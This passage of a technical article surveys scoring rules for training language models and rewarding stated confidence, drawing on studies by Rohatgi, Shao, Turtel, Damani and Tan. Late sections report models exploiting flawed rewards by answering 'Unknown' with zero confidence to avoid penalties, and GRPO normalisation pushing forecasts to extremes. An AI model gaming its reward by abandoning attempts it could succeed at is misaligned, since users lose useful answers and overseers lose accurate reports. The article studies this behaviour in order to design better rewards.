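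It isn't clear how much this applies to real language models, which use the same parameters at every position. The best error in the game is also only 2^(−H), far too small to notice, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a stronger construction exists. The two-model example has neither limitation, but it covers only particular rules, not every per-token loss.

A large ratio is also uninformative unless the best model's error is very small. For texts of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1,000 and a best squared error of 0.01 give a bound of 10 on the squared distance, which can never exceed 2. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt whether this measure of misspecification suits language model pre-training, where the best available error may be large.

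### What better methods can achieve

Some changes to log training remove the total failure but keep the factor H. For example, when a small model learns from a large one, the large model's probabilities are available, so a little of them can be mixed into the small model's probabilities during training. This prevents a huge penalty on any token. The ratio is then of order H, up to a logarithmic factor and the dependence on the chance of failure.

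Without limits on computation, a learner can achieve a ratio that doesn't grow with length at all. The method, which statisticians call the ρ-estimator, compares models in pairs. For each training text, let x be the probability under one model divided by the probability under its rival. The first model's penalty is

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The learner chooses the model whose worst total against any rival is lowest. In the two-model example, model A loses almost a full point to model B on each rare prompt and gains about 0.056 on each of model B's weak prompts. The weak prompts are 69 times as common, so model A wins.

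Comparing every pair is practical for a handful of finished models, but not for all the settings of a neural network. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also propose training several models with the log score on separate parts of the data and using the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. This makes a good result more reliable, but the ratio is still of order H.

They also give evidence that no fast method can do much better. The result concerns a simple class in which the next token's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the text, apart from normalisation. It assumes that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe. The task is to find a hidden set of bits from random strings, each labelled by whether those bits add up to an odd or even number, when some of the labels are wrong. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time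 algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio, or even one that grows like $e^{\sqrt{\log H}}$, which is slower than any power of H. A ratio such as √H remains possible. The result does not apply to learners with access to the true next-token probabilities.

At least for a vocabulary of two tokens, a learner can partly get around the barrier by splitting the text into blocks of K tokens and applying a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block. This reduces the ratio to about H/K. The running time is polynomial for a fixed K but rises steeply as K grows.

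### Coverage of good answers

Model B is better for a user who can sample several answers and recognise a right one. It is right 80% of the time on its weak prompts, so with three attempts it fails on 0.06% of all prompts. Model A still fails on 0.1%, because a hundred coin tosses will practically never produce the right string.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this advantage of log training. They define a model's coverage profile at N as the share of true texts to which the truth gives at least N times as much probability as the model does:

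$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\ge N\right].$$

Lower values of the profile are better. A good profile is provably necessary and sufficient for success when drawing about N answers and keeping the best one. For N = 2, the profile is 0.1% for model A and zero for model B.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and it can be a poor measure of the ratio's tail. It usually grows with the length of the text, even when the error per token is small. At 0.1 per token, a 100-token text has a total divergence of 10. Under the simplest bound, getting within 10 percentage points of the best success rate could then take around e¹⁰⁰ samples, or e²⁰⁰ for a 200-token text.

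In practice, coverage can be much better than this. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task with solutions of different lengths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the coverage profile did not. They prove that log training can improve coverage independently of length, and faster for larger N. Their main theorems assume that the model class contains the truth, but an extension shows that log training can also find a model with good coverage under severe misspecification, even if every model in the class has a high log loss.

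In the same experiments, though, coverage sometimes got worse with more training even as the KL divergence kept falling. Choosing among saved versions of the model with a tournament of pairwise comparisons gave better results with many samples than choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence.

### Training language models on Brier and spherical scores

Until 2024, few alternatives to the log score were used in language generation, because the other rules were impractical to apply to whole texts. Shao and colleagues instead applied the Brier and spherical scores to each token's distribution and summed the results. They scored the probabilities that the model computes internally, rather than those it states in words, which can be rewarded through reinforcement learning.

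They first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, with up to 36 million sentence pairs. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and had the best final results on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score.

Fine-tuning with the new scores reversed the order. One English–German translation model, for example, trained on the log score for 150,000 steps and then on a new score for the last 50,000. Two larger models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, were also fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely the output's wording overlaps with a human reference.

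| Task | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small model (BLEU) | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| English–French, small model (BLEU) | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| News summaries, small model (ROUGE-1) | 39.7 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Four translation tasks, LLaMA-7B (average BLEU) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Four translation tasks, LLaMA-13B (average BLEU) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| News summaries, LLaMA-7B (ROUGE-1) | 28.7 | 32.2 | 30.9 |

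During fine-tuning on English–German, the Brier and spherical scores rose while the log score fell sharply. This could have happened because limited models have different best approximations under different scoring rules, or because the model was still far from any optimum. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Shao and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes with everything else fixed, and they kept training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the log score.

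The rules also produce gradients of very different sizes early in training, when a model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability. The gradient on the correct token's logit is then almost 1 under the log score, 0.006 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score. This matches the order in which the rules performed when models were trained from scratch, though optimisers that rescale their steps make up for part of the difference. Shao and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation, and think that switching rules may help a model improve again after training has stalled.

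The gains from fine-tuning also depended on whether the earlier training used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right token to all the others. On a smaller translation dataset, switching to the spherical score raised the average BLEU from 32.8 to 33.8 for a model trained without smoothing. For a model trained with smoothing, BLEU stayed at about 33.9 with the spherical score, and the Brier score did slightly worse. When Shao and colleagues built a stronger form of smoothing into the two new scores, both raised BLEU to about 34.5.

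BLEU and ROUGE are not proper scores either. They grade a single output, which the researchers found by searching for high-probability text, so a model's scores can improve while its probabilities get worse.

### Objectives for weak and strong models

Later work suggests that the fine-tuning gains may have little to do with proper scoring. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned models to maximise

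$$\frac{q^{\alpha}-1}{\alpha},$$

where q is the probability of the token in the training text. This is the first part of the power family from log to Brier, up to scale, without the sum of powers that makes those rules proper. It still becomes the log score as α approaches zero, but at α = 1 it rewards the probability itself, like the rain forecaster's improper rule.

The choice of α determines how much a model learns from each token. The gradient on the correct token's logit is q^α(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives that token. Under the log score (α = 0), this gradient is about twice as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.5. At α = 1, it is only about a twenty-fifth as large.

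The improper objective was much better for mathematics, where the models were already strong. The table gives average accuracy on five tests, including results for a log score that ignores tokens with probability below 0.2.

| Model | Before | Log | Log, without improbable tokens | Probability itself (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
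| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Dropping the improbable tokens recovers nearly all of the gain, or more. Li and colleagues argue that a strong model gains little from copying every token of a long and possibly noisy solution. On medical questions, where the models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.5 before fine-tuning, the objectives performed about equally well. On puzzles with letters drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01, the log score performed better. A model with almost no prior ability at a task has to learn from tokens to which it gives low probability, and the other objective mostly ignores them.

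Models trained with the Brier or spherical score also learn little from improbable tokens, which could explain much of the improvement in translation that Shao and colleagues found in 2024. If so, the translations improved because training ignored part of the data, and a model large enough to express the true distribution might have shown the same gain.

Newer kinds of language model give other rules more room. The 2025 model of Shao and colleagues predicts a list of numbers that stands for several tokens at once, and it can't compute the probability of any particular list, so the log score is unavailable. They train it on the energy score, a strictly proper rule that needs only samples. If x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model and y is the true list, the score is

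$$\mathbb E\lVert x'-x''\rVert-2\,\mathbb E\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

The second term rewards samples that are close to the truth, even if they don't match it exactly, and the first stops the model from producing the same sample every time. With four tokens per step, the model performed about as well as strong conventional models while using much less computation. It also takes a quarter as many steps to write a text, but nobody has shown that this reduces the build-up of errors that Rohatgi and colleagues describe.

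Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, compared rules more directly, in models that write by gradually removing noise from all positions at once. Each method started from the same trained models and received the same amount of further training. They found that training with the Brier score produced better text than training with either the log score or squared error in the underlying numbers, judged mainly by how predictable the output was to a separate language model. Predictable text can also be repetitive, so this measure alone can't show which model's distribution is closer to the truth.

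## What language models report when rewarded by different rules

A language model can also write its forecast as text, for instance by ending an answer with "0.15", and reinforcement learning can reward the written number. The model answers each question several times, a scoring rule grades each forecast against the outcome, and training makes the forecasts that scored above average more likely.

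Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rules as training rewards. Each run started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used the same 7,076 yes/no questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. The model saw summaries of articles from before a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It answered each training question eight times. The test used 965 other questions, each answered five times, and the event happened in 28.5% of those questions.

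Two of the rules use weight functions from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to decision thresholds near one eighth, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after sorting forecasts into ten bins. Ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

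| Trained on | Log score | Brier score, yes/no form | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **−0.5132** | −0.1653 | **0.043** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | **−0.1648** | 0.057 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | −0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | −0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | −0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
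| Untrained | −0.5585 | −0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The untrained model scored only a little better than a forecaster who always said 28.5%, who would have a log score of −0.598 and a Brier score of −0.204. Training under every rule improved the Brier score by more than random variation in the choice of questions would explain. The differences among the first four rules are much smaller and depend on the method of evaluation. With one answer per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model has the best log score and the best Brier score.

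### Bias, information and noise

Models with similar scores can make different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues separated these errors with a method that Ville Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with things that predict the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a model answers the same question with 10% one time and 40% the next. The method assumes that normally distributed signals underlie the forecasts and outcomes, and estimates how much each component contributes to the expected Brier score. The figures below are reductions in loss, as percentages of the untrained model's estimated loss.

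| Trained on | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | **2.60** | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | **3.70** | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | **6.63** | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same total amount, but in different ways. The log-trained model's forecasts are less noisy, so someone who acts on a single forecast might prefer it. This advantage matters less to someone who can average several forecasts, because averaging removes part of the noise. Taking the median of five answers raised the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026.

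The weight functions partly predict the noise column, though the match is suggestive at best. If reports scatter around the right probability p with a small variance v, the average regret is about ½·v·w(p), so a rule penalizes noise most where its weight is high. Most of these events were unlikely, so the weight at low probabilities matters. Relative to its weight at 0.5, the log score has the most weight at 0.1, followed by Brier, spherical and Beta(8,8), which has almost none. The four rules are in the same order in the noise column. But Beta(2,8) has over four times the log score's relative weight at 0.1, and it barely reduced noise. The order of Brier and spherical also reverses when each question has only one answer.

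The weights better explain why Beta(8,8) did badly. If an event does not happen, lowering a forecast from 0.55 to 0.45 improves the Brier score five times as much as lowering it from 0.15 to 0.05. Under Beta(8,8), the ratio is about 1,900. Beta(8,8) therefore gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish a 5% chance from a 15% chance, and the model trained with it scored lower under Beta(2,8) than the untrained model.

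### Limited capacity or unfinished training

The models' scores under one another's rules are evidence against reading these results as a large-scale version of the harbour office or the two pumps, where each rule selects its own best approximation. All five runs had the same set of reports available, so if each had reached the best one under its own rule, each would have the highest expected score under that rule. Only the log-trained and Brier-trained models came first on their own rules. The spherical-trained model scored 0.8144 on the spherical rule, below the Brier-trained model's 0.8177. On the Beta(8,8) rule, the model trained on that rule came last of the five trained models, with −0.1113 against −0.1078 for the Brier-trained model.

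The smaller of these gaps could be due to chance in the test set, but unfinished training is the more natural explanation. Each run had at most 200 steps of 32 questions, which is less than one pass through the data. The runs also shared one learning rate, although a forecast can lose up to 6.9 points under the log rule as used here and only half a point under Beta(8,8). Tuning the learning rate separately for each rule might have changed the order.

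The runs also used different amounts of computation, since the longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest. The two models trained with the Brier and Beta(8,8) rules wrote the most and gained the most information. Those rules may encourage a model to extract more from the articles, or longer reasoning may do that under any rule. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

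The main comparison has one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each:

| Average of three runs | Log score | Brier score, yes/no form | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-trained | −0.5126 | −0.1651 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier-trained | −0.5242 | −0.1662 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The Brier-trained models no longer ranked better than the log-trained ones, and on average they did slightly worse even on the Brier score. All three log-trained models had a better log score than all three Brier-trained ones, which would happen one time in 20 if the rule made no difference. The pattern in the errors also remained, with Brier training better on information by 2.46% of the loss, but worse on noise by 2.28% and on bias by 1.19%.

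The study is good evidence that rules with the same ideal report can lead to different forecasters after a short period of training, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of limited capacity. Turtel and colleagues used one base model, one dataset and one set of training settings. Isolating the effect of capacity would require training models of several sizes until their scores stopped improving, then checking whether the differences between rules remain and whether they shrink as the models grow.

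All the models read the same articles, so the missing information was the same for every rule. That is not true of an agent that searches for its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained such an agent on a Brier reward and then gave fixed sets of articles to several models. The articles that the trained agent found improved those models' Brier scores, in the general form, by 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held fixed, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model's, so most of the gain came from better use of the evidence.

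### How training can change the rule

Adjusting forecasts before scoring them can change the rule a model faces. Turtel and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring them. For the log score, this is equivalent to setting the weight to zero outside that range. The rule remains proper, but every report below 0.001 earns the same reward, so the rule no longer penalizes errors that matter only to users who act on smaller risks.

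A slightly different limit makes the log score improper. Ye and colleagues consider a version that raises the probability reported for the outcome that occurred to 0.001 if it was lower, and leaves the others unchanged. A forecaster who believes one outcome has a 99.95% chance then gets a better expected score by reporting 100%, because the penalty if another outcome occurs is the same for both reports.

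A more serious distortion comes from a common step in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the family of training methods that both teams used. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the forecasts in a group lie close together around q. Under any smooth proper rule, raising the forecast slightly changes the reward at a rate of (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and −q·w(q) if it doesn't. The standard deviation is proportional to the size of this rate, so dividing by it cancels that size and leaves only the sign. Every such rule then gives the same signal, which pushes forecasts up when the event happens and down equally hard when it doesn't. An event with a 20% chance produces, on average, four pushes down for every push up, whatever the current forecast, so the model learns to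 report zero. The improper rule that sets the reward equal to the probability given to the outcome creates the same incentive.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for several outcomes, where the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier and log scores got worse, whichever of the two was the reward, but the outcome the model rated most likely occurred about as often as before. Turtel and colleagues left the division out, so this problem does not affect their comparison.

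### When the model also chooses the answer

A model that answers a question and then states its confidence chooses what that confidence is about, unlike a forecaster of news events, who can't choose the event. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Ordinary training for reasoning gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a wrong guess scores no worse than not answering, and models become overconfident. Damani and colleagues add a proper score for the stated confidence.

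Let p be the probability that the chosen answer is right. For any given answer, the best confidence to state is p, because the point for correctness does not depend on the confidence. The expected reward for an honest report is then

$$\text{Brier: }\; p-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=p^2,$$

$$\text{log: }\; p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

and the second expression is p minus the entropy.

| Chance that the answer is right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
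|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier | 0 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.250 | 0.423 | 0.810 |
| Correctness plus log | 0 | −0.149 | −0.313 | −0.193 | 0.003 | 0.575 |

With the Brier score, the expected reward always rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct. With the log score, it falls from zero until p is about 0.27 and returns to zero only at about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected reward by writing something certainly wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating a confidence of zero. The model is rewarded for choosing a worse answer, even though its confidence is still honest and it would be perfectly calibrated if it did this on every question.

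The slope of these rewards gives the general condition. If S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are the scores for a confidence of p when the answer is right and wrong, the honest reward rises with p as long as

$$1+S(p,1)-S(p,0)\ge 0.$$

For the yes/no Brier score, the left side is 2p, which is never negative, so it meets the condition. The spherical score also meets it. For the log score, the left side is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus for correctness is large enough for every p.

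The scale of the scoring rule also matters here, unlike for a forecaster who only reports a probability. The general form of the Brier score doubles the penalties. When it is added to one point for correctness, the expected reward for honestly reporting a probability p of being correct is 2p² − p, apart from a constant. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore has a higher expected reward than one with a nonzero chance below 50% of being correct.

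Decision thresholds explain why the Brier version works. Suppose a user with threshold t relies on the answer only if the stated confidence q is at least t, and gains 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the combined reward is twice the total gain of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

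$$2\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = 2qy-q^2 = y-(q-y)^2.$$

A wrong answer with zero confidence is useless to everyone and earns nothing, while an honest answer benefits every user with a threshold below p. If users' thresholds were distributed according to the log score's weights, the total gain from a right answer would be infinite, because so many users would have thresholds near zero.

There is a catch for limited learners. Damani and colleagues' theorem compares only answers with correct confidences. If the confidence q may be wrong, the expected reward under the Brier version is

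$$p^2-(q-p)^2,$$

which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Suppose a model's answers are right 10% of the time on hard questions and 50% on easy ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the model can state only one confidence for all the answers it attempts. If it attempts everything and says 30%, it earns 0.09 on average. If it writes "Unknown" with zero confidence on the hard questions and says 50% on the easy ones, it earns 0.125. A model that could state both confidences would earn 0.13 by attempting everything. The restriction on its confidences makes giving up worthwhile, even though the reward meets the condition.

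### Do models learn to give up?

Damani and colleagues first tested the calculation on a guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer with zero confidence. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such games. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the log reward, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect.

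The same comparison on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining two paragraphs, came out differently:

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

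The log-trained model was a little less accurate but did not collapse. A bad incentive has an effect only if training finds the behaviour that exploits it, and Damani and colleagues suspect that whether this happens depends on the data and the size of the model. A model with 63% accuracy did collapse completely when they rewarded only its Brier score, without the point for correctness. An honest report then earns −p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 0 whether the answer is certainly wrong or certainly right.

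Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, looked for the same behaviour in three smaller models. The table gives the models' accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, which makes a question harder if the answer depended on them.

| Model and questions | Correctness only | Plus Brier | Plus twice Brier | Plus log | Plus 0.19 × log |
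|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), easy | 66.6% | 66.4% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), hard | 21.3% | 18.9% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 4 (E2B), easy | 63.5% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 (E2B), hard | 16.9% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 18.1% | 20.2% |

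As the calculation predicts, both Qwen models lost accuracy under the log reward and the doubled Brier reward, with proportionally larger losses on hard questions and larger losses under the log reward, which has the higher break-even point. In one training batch under the doubled Brier reward, Qwen 2.5 answered one question all eight times with 60 to 70% confidence, and on another it wrote a variant of "Unknown" with zero confidence all eight times. The reduced log score in the last column did almost no harm. It creates a bad incentive only below a probability of 1 in 203, and the lowest confidence the models could state was 1 in 202.

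Gemma doesn't fit the prediction. It gave up on hard questions under the doubled Brier reward but not under the log reward, even though the log reward creates an incentive to do so on a wider range of questions. Results on mathematics were also uneven. On one difficult set, Qwen 2.5 lost nearly all its accuracy under both flawed rewards, while Qwen 3 kept its accuracy. Tan and colleagues don't establish the reasons for these differences.

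Even the sound Brier reward made Qwen 3 decline to answer 25% of the hard questions, compared with 6% when only correctness was rewarded. The wrong confidences described above could be the cause. The incentive to try is also weak, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average.

Tan and colleagues had more success in predicting the direction of calibration errors. They built a range of sound rewards whose weights fall or rise with the threshold. A reward penalises overestimating p less than underestimating it by the same amount if its weight falls, and more if its weight rises. Models trained on rewards with more weight at high thresholds were generally less overconfident. The exception was Qwen 3 on mathematics, where many answers were in an invalid format. On easy questions in the difficult mathematics set, Qwen 2.5 had 33% accuracy after training on the reward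 with the most steeply rising weight, 1/(1 − c), compared with 53% after training on correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty for overconfidence early in training favours answers given with low confidence, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

The log and Brier scores are easier to compare cleanly when the answers are fixed. Damani and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter classifiers with each score to judge whether another model's answers were right. On the kind of question the classifiers were trained on, the two scores led to the same squared error to two decimal places (0.22 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on mathematics). On unfamiliar datasets, the log-trained classifier had lower error after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32), and the Brier-trained one had lower error after training on mathematics (0.28 against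 0.34).

Damani and colleagues also varied the size of such classifiers, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smaller ones judged answers better when the text included the answering model's analysis of its own uncertainty, while the largest did about as well without it. This suggests that the smaller classifiers could not extract the relevant features from the solution. However, the experiment did not compare scoring rules at each size. The three models of Tan and colleagues differ in family and earlier training as well as in size, so the contrast between Gemma and the Qwen models can't be attributed to capacity.
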